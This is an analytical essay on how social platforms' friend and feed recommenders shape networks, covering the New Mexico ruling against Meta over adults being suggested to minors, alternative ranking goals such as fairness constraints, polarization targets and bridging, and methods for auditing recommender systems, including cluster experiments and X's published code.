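When an algorithm suggests an adult to a child, the harm comes mainly from the resulting connection. Once connected, the adult can message the child privately, and the connection remains even if the platform later changes its software. Judge Biedscheid found that, for grooming and sextortion (threatening to publish someone's intimate images), the most significant harm comes from the connections that algorithms recommend between adults and adolescents. The judge excluded WhatsApp from the nuisance finding, partly because it does not recommend people.

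The documents establish that Meta's software made dangerous introductions in large numbers, but not what share of all abuse began with one. A psychiatrist testified in the same case that predators target children through social media, including WhatsApp, and New Mexico's own representative named Snapchat as the main platform for sextortion. An expert estimated that nearly 71,000 children in the state experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023, but that figure covers every kind of technology and does not show how many of the offenders met a child through a suggestion.

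Posts can harm people who form no new ties. Lieff Cabraser cites an internal finding that, for 10 percent of teenagers, 57 percent of the recommendations on Instagram's Explore page were posts likely to make people compare their own appearance unfavorably with others'. The 2018 feed change is another example, since the complaints were about what people saw from friends they already had. People who join an extremist group are exposed both through their new ties to other members and through the posts they start to receive from them.

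The evidence about time spent covers features such as notifications and endless scrolling, as well as ranking. According to one internal document in the brief, the ranked feed increased time spent in the app by 40 percent. Another records that people who stopped using Facebook became less depressed and anxious. Meta halted that project on the grounds that negative news coverage had biased participants' answers. This is a reasonable concern, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may expect to feel better. But Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked colleagues whether they could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage.

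Friend suggestions can contribute to this harm indirectly, because they increased use of both VK and Kwai, but their effect is probably small compared with the feed's.

Zachary Ward, an expert for New Mexico, estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 in the state had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21 percent of those with such a concern, which implies that about 48 in every 100 children had one and 38 would have had one anyway. Ward used a review of medical research and a 2023 state survey, adjusting for other influences that the survey recorded. Meta's experts objected that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm, but the judge found their approach too restrictive. Unhappy children may also use social media more, and a survey taken at one time can't fully separate this from social media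 making children unhappy. Ward's estimate covers every platform and feature, so even if it is right, it does not show how much of the harm came from Meta's suggestions of people or groups.

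## Writing down a goal other than engagement

Instagram's software was working as intended when it suggested minors to groomers, so better predictions would not have prevented those suggestions. Engineers who want different suggestions have to specify a different goal. The six main ways to do this are to forbid certain pairs, require equal treatment of different groups of candidates, value a tie by what happens after people accept it, set a target for the whole network, reward approval across groups, or let users choose the goal.

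### Pairs the software may never suggest

A hard exclusion removes a pair of users before ranking, however high the pair would score. In August 2026 the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to apply one in that state, so Meta may not suggest the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them. Adults can still search for a teenager by name, so that relatives can find each other. A penalty in the scoring formula would protect teenagers less, because high enough predicted engagement could outweigh it.

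The rule fails when the platform has the wrong age. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult gets no protection, and if Karl registers as a 15-year-old, the software can keep suggesting teenagers to him. Judge Biedscheid called age verification "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents" but found that it is hard to do. People near 18 often have a driver's license or a purchase history, but people near 13 have few such records, and a federal privacy law limits what Meta can collect about children under 13.

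An exclusion also covers only the category that someone has written down. The closest thing to a test of this is Meta's older filter for suspicious adults, which still let some through years after Meta introduced it. A rule based on age alone is broader, but it also blocks harmless introductions, such as one between a teenager and a local music teacher. Hard exclusions therefore suit harms so serious that few people would accept them in exchange for other benefits.

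### Equal treatment of the people suggested

Fairness constraints limit how differently a recommender can treat groups of candidates. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) reports that LinkedIn tested one on its connection suggestions, with frequent and infrequent users of the site as the groups. Infrequent users appear less often in the model's training data, so the model may rank them too low. They then get fewer invitations and remain scarce in the next round of data.

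The constraint, called equality of opportunity, applies to candidates whom viewers chose to invite. Among these people, scores must have the same distribution in both groups:

$$P(\text{score}\le t\mid \text{frequent, invited})=P(\text{score}\le t\mid \text{infrequent, invited})\quad\text{for every } t$$

To do this, the engineers replace each score with a percentile within the candidate's own group. Suppose Eve uses LinkedIn daily and scores 0.30, higher than those of 60 percent of the frequent members whom viewers invited. Fay rarely logs in and scores 0.20, higher than those of 80 percent of the infrequent members whom viewers invited. Their new scores are 0.60 and 0.80, so Fay now ranks above Eve. The method also corrects for position on the list. If a position draws half as many invitations as the top position would for the same person, each invitation from it counts twice.

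In a test on live traffic, infrequent members received 5.72 percent more invitations and accepted 4.85 percent more. Frequent members saw no statistically significant change. With a stricter constraint, which also equalizes scores among the people viewers did not invite, the increases for infrequent members were 2.77 and 2.26 percent. LinkedIn also says, in an account summarized in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, that engagement did not fall and that the recommendations now favor people with fewer pending requests.

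In this case, fairness also helped the company grow, because an invitation gives an infrequent member a reason to come back. Nandy and colleagues mention that such methods could also protect gender and race, but their live test covered neither. To use the method for those characteristics, a platform would need to know members' gender and race. According to *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), more than 10 million members had told LinkedIn something about their identity by 2023. That is only about 1 percent of the membership.

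The constraint also relies on viewers' choices to decide who was a good candidate. If viewers pass over well-suited women, those women count as poor matches, and the method does nothing for them. The LinkedIn paper also acknowledges that equal treatment by the software can't correct a group's under-representation in an industry. It suggests that a product could reserve part of the screen for under-represented people and use the model to rank candidates within that space. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that traditional fairness measures treat people as isolated data points. In the glass-ceiling model, for example, red members lose ties partly because earlier newcomers failed to connect with them, and a constraint on today's scores does not restore those ties.

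### Valuing what happens after a tie forms

Instead of counting acceptances, a company can estimate what each tie will be worth:

$$\text{expected value}=P(\text{accept})\times E(\text{value}\mid\text{accept})$$

This calculation put Hana ahead of Gil when the company valued extra visits. The company could instead measure whether two people still talk after six months, say they are glad to have connected, or still use the platform a year later.

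Snapchat's engineers came close to the first of these by reporting two-way messages between new friends, though they did not train their model on them. Retention is a weaker measure of users' interests because it can miss benefits such as job leads from diverse contacts.

Counting conversations has the opposite problem, because it includes some that nobody should encourage. A long exchange between Karl and a child would count as a success, and so would a quarrel. Asking people directly avoids this, but few will answer. Suppose a platform gets an answer about one new tie in 1,000. A model has to predict the other 999 answers, and the most plentiful data for this are clicks and messages. If the model relies on them too heavily, the platform will in effect be optimizing engagement again.

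Long-term outcomes are also slow to measure. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so a company that tests each version for two weeks could choose one that people later dislike.

### Targets for the whole network

Engineers can also choose ties for their combined effect. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, looked for the network that would make the sum of polarization and disagreement as small as possible, given a fixed total weight of ties. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the sum has a short formula:

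$$P+D=\bar{s}^{\,T}(I+L)^{-1}\bar{s}$$

Here P is polarization, D is disagreement, s̄ lists how far each person's innate opinion is from the average, and I and L are the same as in the model's earlier formula.

Musco and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three people, whose opinions are 0, 0 and 1, and a recommender that can add one tie. If it connects the two who agree, disagreement is 0 and polarization stays at 0.67. If it connects two who disagree, disagreement is 0.11 but polarization falls to 0.22, so the sum of the two measures is half as large as with the first tie. Pursuing either measure alone can have unwanted results. Cutting a tie removes disagreement but raises polarization, as Ana and Dina's case showed. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (2019) notes that minimizing polarization may not make disagreement small.

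The sum is also convex, so a computer can improve the network step by step without getting stuck on a solution that is only better than similar ones. Musco and colleagues prove that disagreement alone is not convex and report that other weightings can also be non-convex. Equal weights therefore make the problem easier to solve, but someone still has to judge how much disagreement is worth accepting for less polarization.

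On the Twitter network that Chitra and Musco also used, the method cut the sum from 199.84 to 30.11. The best network spread its weight over 120,000 ties, about 80 percent of all possible pairs, but a version with only 3,455 ties, fewer than the original 3,638, did almost as well. The paper reports that the sum on Reddit fell about 60,000-fold, from 138.02 to 0.0022, but these figures can't both be right. Under the paper's formula, the sum can start at 138 only if innate opinions are far apart. If each of the original 8,969 ties had a weight of 1 and opinions ran from −1 to 1, no rearrangement could bring the sum below about 0.5.

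The best networks looked closer to random than to two separate camps or a network of ties mainly between opposing camps. The method's main weakness is that it assigns ties without accounting for whether the people have met, like each other or would accept the suggestion. Its benefits also depend on the model's assumption that people always move toward their contacts' opinions.

### The same three candidates under different goals

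Suppose a platform can suggest Eve, Fay or Leo to Ana. Leo is a 15-year-old from Ana's running club, and she would probably accept him out of politeness. Ana's and Eve's innate opinions are 1, Fay's is 0 and Leo's is −1. To simplify the arithmetic, the last column ignores everyone's other ties and gives the new tie a weight of 1.

| Candidate | Chance that Ana accepts | Chance they still talk after six months, if she accepts | Expected lasting conversations | Polarization plus disagreement with the tie |
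|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 2.75 |
| Fay | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 2.42 |
| Leo | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 1.42 |

Ranking by acceptance puts Leo first, then Eve, then Fay. Adding a hard exclusion for minors removes Leo and leaves Eve ahead of Fay. Ranking by lasting conversation puts Fay first, then Eve, then Leo. Ranking by the network target puts Leo first, then Fay, then Eve.

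Leo ranks first under the network target because he disagrees with Ana most. In this simple case, a new tie lowers the sum by a third of the squared difference between the two innate opinions, so the reduction is 1.33 for Leo, 0.33 for Fay and zero for Eve. Allowing for the chance that Ana accepts doesn't change the order. The formula doesn't include age, so a platform that adopted such a target would still need the exclusion. If it removed Leo before ranking the others, Fay would rank first under both lasting conversation and the network target.

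### Rewarding approval across groups

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. They do not aim for everyone to agree, and they distinguish destructive conflict from constructive conflict. One way to rank posts for bridging is by diverse approval, which favors posts that people on different sides like.

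A simple version multiplies the two sides' approval rates. Suppose 60 percent of Ana's side and 5 percent of Dina's side would like one post, while 30 percent of each side would like another. If the sides are the same size, the first post gets more likes overall, 32.5 percent against 30. But the second post, which has support on both sides, ranks higher because its product is 0.09 and the first post's is 0.03.

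Stray and colleagues included such a method among their five rankings. A language model judged whether an average Democrat and an average Republican would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. For 1,433 people, posts that passed this test replaced other posts on political and social issues. Polarization was lower among these users, but not significantly, and they spent significantly less time on X.

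Another ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, again without a significant effect on polarization. A version that also demoted insults and moral outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. But the two versions did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't establish that the demotion caused the reduction. Adding news, which is not a bridging method in the same sense, reduced polarization by about as much, 0.044.

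Across all five rankings, people's trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The gap in warmth toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as it has widened every two and a half years in the United States. A review of other attempts to reduce hostility between parties found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees, but most of those attempts were single sessions whose effects may not last. Stray and colleagues argue that a ranking can run indefinitely and reach everyone on a platform.

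These trials changed which posts people saw. A friend recommender could apply the same idea by favoring candidates who are on good terms with people on both sides, but the trials don't show whether users would accept such suggestions or benefit from them.

Bridging also depends on which divide the designers choose. A ranking that rewards approval from both Democrats and Republicans may bury a post about a problem that affects a small minority and interests neither party. It would also promote a comforting falsehood that both sides enjoy. And when a language model predicts what an average Republican would value, its errors affect which posts count as common ground.

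### Goals that users choose

Platforms could leave the goal to each user. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that scores posts with language models and lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. In general form, the user sets a weight for each value:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k u_k\,v_k(\text{post})$$

Here v is how strongly a post expresses value k, and u is how much the user wants of that value. Bluesky's custom feeds let people use a ranking that someone else has built. A language model could also turn a written request into weights. If Ana asked for people in her field whom her university friends don't know, that would be a reason to rank Fay above Eve.

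Such controls are useful only if people can tell what they do. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a test of this with 141 participants. A browser extension collected posts from each person's own feed on X. In each of four rounds, the participant saw two 20-post versions of the feed side by side, one using X's engagement ranking and the other ranked by a specified value, and had to pick out the second. This is a sensible first check, but someone who can recognize a feed ranked for wisdom may still not want to read it every day.

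User control works best when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it, but a friend suggestion also affects the person suggested. If Karl could tell the software to find young swimmers, it would serve his goal. Eve may not want to appear on a list that Ana designed. Platforms would have to apply exclusions and the preferences of the people who might be suggested before following anyone's instructions. Many people may also never change the default, so the company would still choose the goal for them.

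### When a measure drifts from its purpose

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a small example of how easily a measure can go wrong. Its designers had planned to promote nuanced comments, using software that was supposed to recognize nuance. They dropped the software before using it in the trial's rankings because they found that it mostly picked out long comments. They also dropped the detectors for profanity and sexual language, which too often flagged constructive posts. If a platform had used the nuance score for a year, people who post for a living would presumably have learned to write longer posts.

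The trial's main outcome, the gap between how warmly participants rated their own party and the other, also needs careful interpretation. It narrowed both because participants became warmer toward the other party and because they became cooler toward their own. If Ana rates her own party at 80 degrees and the other at 20, the gap is 60. It falls to 50 if she warms to the other party by 10 degrees or cools toward her own by 10. If a company rewarded its engineers for narrowing the gap, they could succeed by making people dislike everyone. In this trial, social trust rose, which counts against the idea that participants simply came to dislike everyone.

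Network measures have the same weakness. In the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, polarization can fall to zero because everyone has reached the same extreme. This result and Facebook's formula for "meaningful social interactions" both suggest tracking several outcomes, including some that the software does not optimize, and changing the formula when those outcomes begin to diverge.

### Whose ends the network serves

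A target for the whole network also poses a problem because it uses people's relationships for a purpose they did not choose. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. They reply that they tried to make conflict more constructive without removing it. Their participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform that adopted such a target for everyone would probably not ask for consent.

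The objection is stronger for friendships than for posts. Ana can scroll past a post in a second, whereas a friendship may last for years and gives another person access to her. She is also likely to assume that "people you may know" is meant to help her. If the software suggested someone in order to moderate her politics, the label would mislead her.

The burden may also fall unevenly. In a network of 1,000 people where 100 belong to a minority, giving every majority member one tie to the minority would require an average of nine ties to the majority for each minority member. Where the majority is hostile, minority members would have more contact across groups than majority members, despite having the most reason to avoid it.

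Musco and colleagues first choose the best ties for a given set of opinions. They then keep the network fixed and calculate which people's innate opinions to change, within a budget, to lower the same sum. They present this second problem as a way to understand targeted advertising or recommendations. But a company whose only goal was to lower the sum would have no reason to prefer introducing people to each other over changing their opinions.

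Engagement targets have the same problem, however. A company that suggests Hana because she will bring Ana back to the app is also using a friendship for its own ends, usually without saying so. A platform therefore still interferes with people's ties even if it has no network target. It could make either kind of goal more acceptable by publishing it and letting users opt out. It could also use a network target only to decide between candidates whom the user would value about equally. That would reduce the target's effect on the network, but users would not lose good suggestions for the sake of the target.

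Someone still has to decide which network structure is good, and no single measure covers every purpose because different purposes call for different structures. Job seekers benefit from contacts outside their usual circle. Laboratory planners raised cooperation partly by surrounding defectors with cooperators, while Musco and colleagues' best networks looked almost random. Members of marginalized groups may need a dense cluster of people like themselves, and a target for more ties across groups could break up that cluster. The New Mexico judge recognized the value of such communities and declined to order changes to the algorithms' design.

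Ovadya and Thorburn describe one way to involve the public, called a mini-public. A randomly selected, representative group discusses a policy question with impartial facilitators, as citizens have done on abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France. A regulator or company could ask such a group which trade-offs a friend recommender should make. Its members could not consent on behalf of every user, but they would have a smaller stake in the answer than the company's growth team.

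### Are other goals practical?

In his testimony for New Mexico, Arvind Narayanan argued that Meta could pursue other goals with the technology it already has. Its algorithms use large amounts of data to improve on whatever measure the developers choose. "Right now it's getting better at showing engaging content," he said. He suggested that Meta could optimize for education, give safety and well-being more weight, ask users more often what they truly value, and rely less on impulsive reactions. It could also measure value over the long run instead of in the very short experiments he found to be common at Meta. Judge Biedscheid accepted that maximizing engagement is not the only way to design such algorithms.

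Companies reply that engagement already tracks value to users. Adam Mosseri has made this argument about chronological feeds, and he testified that Instagram's ranking had become more sophisticated at understanding people's interests. The argument has some force, since even Ovadya and Thorburn, who want platforms to rely less on engagement, agree that clicks and comments are often an effective guide to what people want, although these signals can also encourage misleading, outrageous or addictive posts. But chronological feeds are a poor test of Narayanan's proposal to give the ranking algorithm a different goal, because they have no ranking algorithm.

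The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a better test, but its results don't clearly support either side. Averaged over the five rankings, people spent more time on X but rated their experiences across the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Time spent and satisfaction can therefore move in opposite directions, which weakens the companies' argument. But the drop also shows that a goal chosen for social benefit can make a product less pleasant. Most of it came from adding news, which lowered ratings by 0.068 standard deviations, and from posts that challenged political stereotypes, which lowered them by 0.064.

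The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones comes closest to supporting Narayanan. It reduced polarization without a significant drop in users' ratings. Like most of the other rankings, it appeared to reduce the time users spent on Facebook and Reddit by seconds a day. Few users would miss those seconds, but they matter to a company that earns its money from attention.

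## How a system that changes a network can be audited

In an audit, someone other than a system's builders checks what the system does against a stated standard. Researchers often use the term more narrowly, to mean querying an algorithm repeatedly and drawing conclusions from its outputs, as *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) does with a Reddit feed. That method covers only part of what a friend recommender does, because the recommender's lists of names lead to new ties, including some between people who never saw a list.

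An auditor has to establish the company's stated goal, the goal its engineers wrote into the code, and the effect on ties between users, because these can differ. Facebook's 2018 feed formula rewarded comments between friends, as announced, but the company's own data scientists reported unhealthy side effects. An auditor who compared only the announcement with the formula might have missed these effects. Friend recommenders can fail in the same way. In an experiment on SocialBlue, a network inside IBM, people accepted friend-of-friend suggestions more often than other kinds but interacted least over the resulting ties, according to a summary by Zhang and colleagues. A recommender built to raise acceptances would have met its goal while creating the ties people used least.

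Official audits don't always examine effects. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviews the audit reports that European law requires of large platforms. It finds that the reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, and that auditors overlooked how people experience the controls over recommendations.

### Why an ordinary test can miss half the effect

Suppose a platform tests a new recommender on a random half of its users. The new version leads each person who has it to send four extra invitations a month, and everyone accepts. Half of these invitations go to other people with the new version and half go to the comparison group. A person with the new version gains six ties, four from invitations sent and two from invitations received. A person in the comparison group gains two. The test therefore measures an effect of four ties per person. But if everyone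 had the new version, each person would send four invitations and receive four, for a gain of eight.

This is interference, and a smaller test group doesn't remove it. If only 10 percent of users have the new version, people in the comparison group gain just 0.4 ties each. People with the new version also receive fewer invitations from one another and gain 4.4 ties each, so the difference is still four.

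Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If people accept only a limited number of invitations a month, extra invitations from the test group crowd out those from the comparison group, and the test counts ties that moved between groups as gains. Interference can even make a good change look bad. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feed that shows people more complex material. Their own activity falls, but they share more, which raises activity among their contacts. A test on individuals could show a loss even though the platform as a whole had gained.

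### Randomizing clusters

One remedy is cluster randomization, which *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) develops for large social networks. Software divides the network into clusters of people with many ties to one another, and everyone in a cluster gets the same version. More of the invitations then stay among people with that version. The improvement depends on how many do:

| Comparison in the invitation example | Extra ties with the new version | Extra ties with the old version | Measured effect |
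|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has it, or nobody does | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Random individuals have it | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Random clusters have it, and 20% of invitations stay inside | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Random clusters have it, and 80% of invitations stay inside | 7.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

LinkedIn's network is close to the case in the third row. When its engineers divided the network into 10,000 clusters, the average member still had about 80 percent of their connections outside their own cluster.

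Clusters also make the estimate less precise. People in the same cluster tend to behave alike, so each additional member tells the analyst less than a stranger would. If every cluster has m members and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 10 million people in 10,000 clusters and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. The test is then as precise as one on 910,000 independent people, and its margin of error is 3.3 times as wide as it would be if all 10 million were independent.

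Engineers therefore have to choose between bias and noise. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes how Facebook runs mixed experiments, in which it randomizes some people individually and others by cluster. According to the paper, many product changes probably don't need clusters, because weak interference harms the results less than the loss of precision would. A friend recommender probably does need them, since every tie it creates affects two people.

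Running both designs side by side also tests for interference, because their results should agree if users don't affect one another. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) used this test on a change in LinkedIn's feed. Interference was plausible there because a new ranking for some members can change what their contacts see.

### LinkedIn's ego clusters

*Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023) reports that cluster tests had little success at LinkedIn because there were too few clusters and too much interference between them. The company switched to many small clusters, each made up of one person, called the ego, and that person's contacts. Its software picks about 200,000 egos and flips a coin for each to decide whether all of that ego's contacts get the new version or the old one. Analysts then compare only the egos. Giving every ego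 the same version isolates the influence of their contacts, while giving each ego the same version as their contacts measures the total effect.

Each person can belong to only one cluster, so if Dina is a contact of both Ana and Ben, the coin flip for Ben's cluster may decide which version she gets. Suppose a quarter of Ana's contacts are in other clusters, and half of those have the new version. Then 87.5 percent of her contacts have the new version if her cluster gets it, and 12.5 percent if her cluster gets the old one. The difference is 75 percentage points instead of 100, so the test measures about three quarters of the contacts' influence, assuming that influence grows in proportion to the number of contacts who have the new version.

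This design, too, reduces precision. To measure 200,000 egos, LinkedIn has to assign versions to 10 million people. Only one in 50 of them contributes a measurement, so the margin of error is about seven times as wide as it would be if all of them did.

This design suits a feed better than a friend recommender because it assumes that what happens to Ana depends only on her own version and her contacts' versions. New invitations come from people like Eve, who isn't yet a contact and whose version Ana's coin doesn't control. Large clusters or separate regions work better for auditing a friend recommender, but they still handle ties between a cluster with the new version and a cluster with the old one badly, because those ties belong to neither condition. These include many of the ties across groups that an auditor needs to count.

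### Holdout groups and slow effects

A holdout group is a group of users whom a company keeps on the old version, or without suggestions, after everyone else has the new one. A holdout that lasts for months can reveal effects that a two-week test misses.

A short test can overstate how many ties a recommender adds, because early suggestions connect a backlog of people who already know each other, as they did on Facebook in 2008. If a recommender adds five ties per person in its first month and one in each later month, it adds 16 in a year, but a company that multiplies the first month by 12 will predict 60.

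A short test can also miss effects that depend on newcomers, such as the delayed rise in inequality that Zhang and colleagues found in simulations. They measured the gap between a network with suggestions and the same network without them at two dates, and called the change in that gap the delayed effect. A holdout can capture such effects only if the company adds new members to it as they join.

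Interference affects holdouts too. If the company chooses individuals at random, they still receive invitations from everyone else, and their networks gradually come to resemble those of people who get suggestions. Holding out whole regions reduces this problem but leaves few of them to compare. People in the holdout may also lose something useful, such as the job leads that weak ties brought LinkedIn's members, so an auditor should set an end date in advance. Some rules, such as a ban on suggesting children to adults they don't know, should have no holdout, because nobody could justify lifting the ban in one region to measure its benefit elsewhere.

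### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can rarely randomize a platform's suggestions, but they can run test accounts, often called sock puppets, to see what the platform shows a user with a known history. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 TikTok accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25, each assigned a target political leaning. After training the accounts, the researchers checked the recommended videos to see whether TikTok had learned that leaning. They collected about 60 recommendations per account without triggering "watch" events, because watching a video might have changed what TikTok recommended next.

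Language models can now operate such accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a model reads each post and decides, based on an assigned persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers told the model to respond actively to at least one post in five, but it had no record of its earlier choices, so it could not keep count.

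Researchers can audit a friend recommender directly by using test accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions a 2024 audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" in which some accounts built their networks with the recommender's help and others without it. This comparison shows only how the suggestions affect an account that accepts them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often deceive the platform by hiding that their accounts are fake, so that it treats them normally. Real users may also interact with these accounts without knowing they are fake, and an account that befriends them adds false ties to the network under study.

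Data from real users avoids this artificiality. People can download their own records and donate them to researchers. In August 2026, X began offering users who have posted at least ten times in the past month a file that shows whether it has applied labels to their account or posts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Researchers could collect these files from volunteers and test whether some kinds of users receive more labels than others. However, the labels concern the visibility of posts. An audit of a friend recommender would need a file that lists every suggestion and what the user did with it.

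Browser extensions can record information missing from a data file. Gauthier and colleagues used one in their 2026 study of X's feed. A similar extension could record the names under "People You May Know," their order, and which ones the user ignored. It would miss suggestions inside phone apps. People willing to install a researcher's software may also not be typical users, and the same is true of people who donate their data.

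Some companies provide interfaces through which approved researchers can search public material. The Meta Content Library, for example, covers posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) tests how complete such interfaces are by checking whether they return the posts that test accounts had seen. The accounts collected posts from TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and from Instagram during the 2025 German election. The researchers queried the interfaces later, between March and June 2025, so a post could be missing because the interface was incomplete or because its author or the platform had removed it. Even a complete archive of public posts would not contain the friend suggestions that each user received.

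### X's published code

Of these methods, only published code lets an outsider read the goal as the engineers wrote it. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X did so in 2023, September 2025 and several times in 2026.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. At 13 points, the decision depended on something X had not released, such as the ranking model or the instructions given to Grok, the language model that labels posts. The live values of the 30 ranking weights were also missing. The published code sets them all to zero, which would give every post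 the same score, so X must use other values on its servers.

The audit also shows that outsiders can easily misread code. In 2023, X multiplied the score of a post from an account with a paid blue checkmark by four for the account's followers and by two for other users. Code for boosting verified accounts remains in the 2025 release, but Bekavac and Mayer found that the live system no longer runs it. The checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, but the release doesn't show whether it raises or lowers a score.

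Part of X's friend recommender is in the release as well. X gives each account a reputation score based on PageRank:

$$\text{reputation}=130+5.21\,\ln(\text{PageRank})$$

The software rounds the result, keeps it between 0 and 100, and lowers it for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. To suggest accounts to a person, the recommendation service then starts from accounts the person recently followed that score below 40. This may serve the same purpose as the Adamic–Adar score, since following an obscure account is better evidence of Ana's interests than following a celebrity. An outsider can reproduce the formula but can't tell how many of the suggestions people see begin this way.

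Bekavac and Mayer did not analyze the rewritten system that X published in January 2026. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the release included the code to run the algorithm but not the model. The release also left out the training data and, "for security reasons," the ranking weights. In May, X added a version that outsiders can run from start to finish, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026).

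The largest release came on August 13, when X published its filters and ranking weights. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reports that X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether the system is fair. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that the release showed X had cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. An anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing*, lists what X still withheld, including the trained values of the live ranking model, the store of who follows whom, and the instructions for labeling posts. Its anonymity is a reason for caution, though anyone can check the list against the published files.

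Outsiders also can't confirm from the files that X runs the same code and settings on its servers. Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to let third-party reviewers check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would show what goal is written into the code, but not how the system affects social ties, because that also depends on how people respond.

### Four measures for a friend recommender

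An audit could report four measures that follow from the research on recommenders and from the New Mexico case.

| Measure | Data it needs | What only the company holds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new ties that suggestions caused | New ties in comparable regions with and without suggestions | The ability to withhold suggestions, and the source of each tie |
| Concentration of suggestions | How often each account appeared, including accounts that never did | The full log of suggestions |
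| Ties across groups | The groups of both people in each suggestion and each tie | Ignored suggestions and private ties |
| Rate of prohibited pairs | A random sample of suggestions and an independent check of ages | The log, and the evidence behind each recorded age |

Suggestions cause a smaller share of ties than people form by accepting them, because some of those ties would have formed anyway. Zhang and colleagues cite accounts that credit more than half of all links to recommendations. Suppose people in a region with suggestions form 12 ties a month, six of them by accepting a suggestion, while people in a similar region without suggestions form nine. Accepted suggestions account for half of the 12 ties, but suggestions caused only three, or 25 percent. The company's log is enough to calculate the 50 percent, but estimating the 25 percent requires an experiment.

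For concentration, an auditor can list accounts from the least to the most often suggested and calculate the Gini coefficient:

$$G=\frac{2\sum_i i\,d_i}{n\sum_i d_i}-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of accounts and d is how often the account in position i appeared. If four accounts appeared 0, 2, 8 and 10 times, G is 0.45. Leaving out the account that never appeared would lower G to 0.27. Donated lists make G too low in the same way, because they contain only the people the software suggested.

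To measure ties across groups, an auditor can subtract a group's share of the population from the share of its ties that stay inside the group. The result should be zero if people connect at random, but only if the auditor counts each tie from both ends. Zhang and colleagues define a similar measure that counts each tie once. For a group with 30 percent of users, their measure gives about −0.12 even when ties are random, which an auditor could mistake for a preference for outsiders. Calculating the measure separately for suggestions shown, suggestions accepted and ties formed without suggestions would help separate the software's influence from people's own choices.

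An estimate of the rate of prohibited pairs should account for both sampling error and wrong ages in the platform's records. Suppose an auditor samples 100,000 suggestions shown to adults and finds 20 people whom the platform has recorded as minors. The rate is 0.020 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.012 to 0.031 percent. If 2 percent of the suggested accounts registered to adults actually belong to minors, the sample contains about 2,000 more minors, a hundred times as many as the records show. A company could therefore report a rate close to zero that matches its records but greatly understates how often it suggests minors to adults.

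Suggestions of minors to adults are too rare for outsiders to measure well. If 25 test accounts each received 60 suggestions and none was a minor, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2 percent. At that rate, on a platform that makes ten million suggestions to adults a day, minors would be suggested to adults 20,000 times a day. The uncertainty is greater if suggestions to the same account tend to be similar.

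### Two people in every tie

A volunteer who donates her list of friends to a study also identifies those friends, who may know nothing about the study. If 1,000 volunteers have 200 friends each, researchers could receive data on as many as 200,000 people who never consented. Lists of suggestions can reveal more than lists of friends. If a therapist's clients all have her number in their phones, software that uses address books may suggest them to one another, and a client who donated his list of suggestions would expose the others.

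Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because a person's pattern of ties can identify them. If Ana is the only person with exactly 212 friends who belongs to both her running club and a chemistry alumni group, anyone who knows this can find her entry and then identify some of her contacts.

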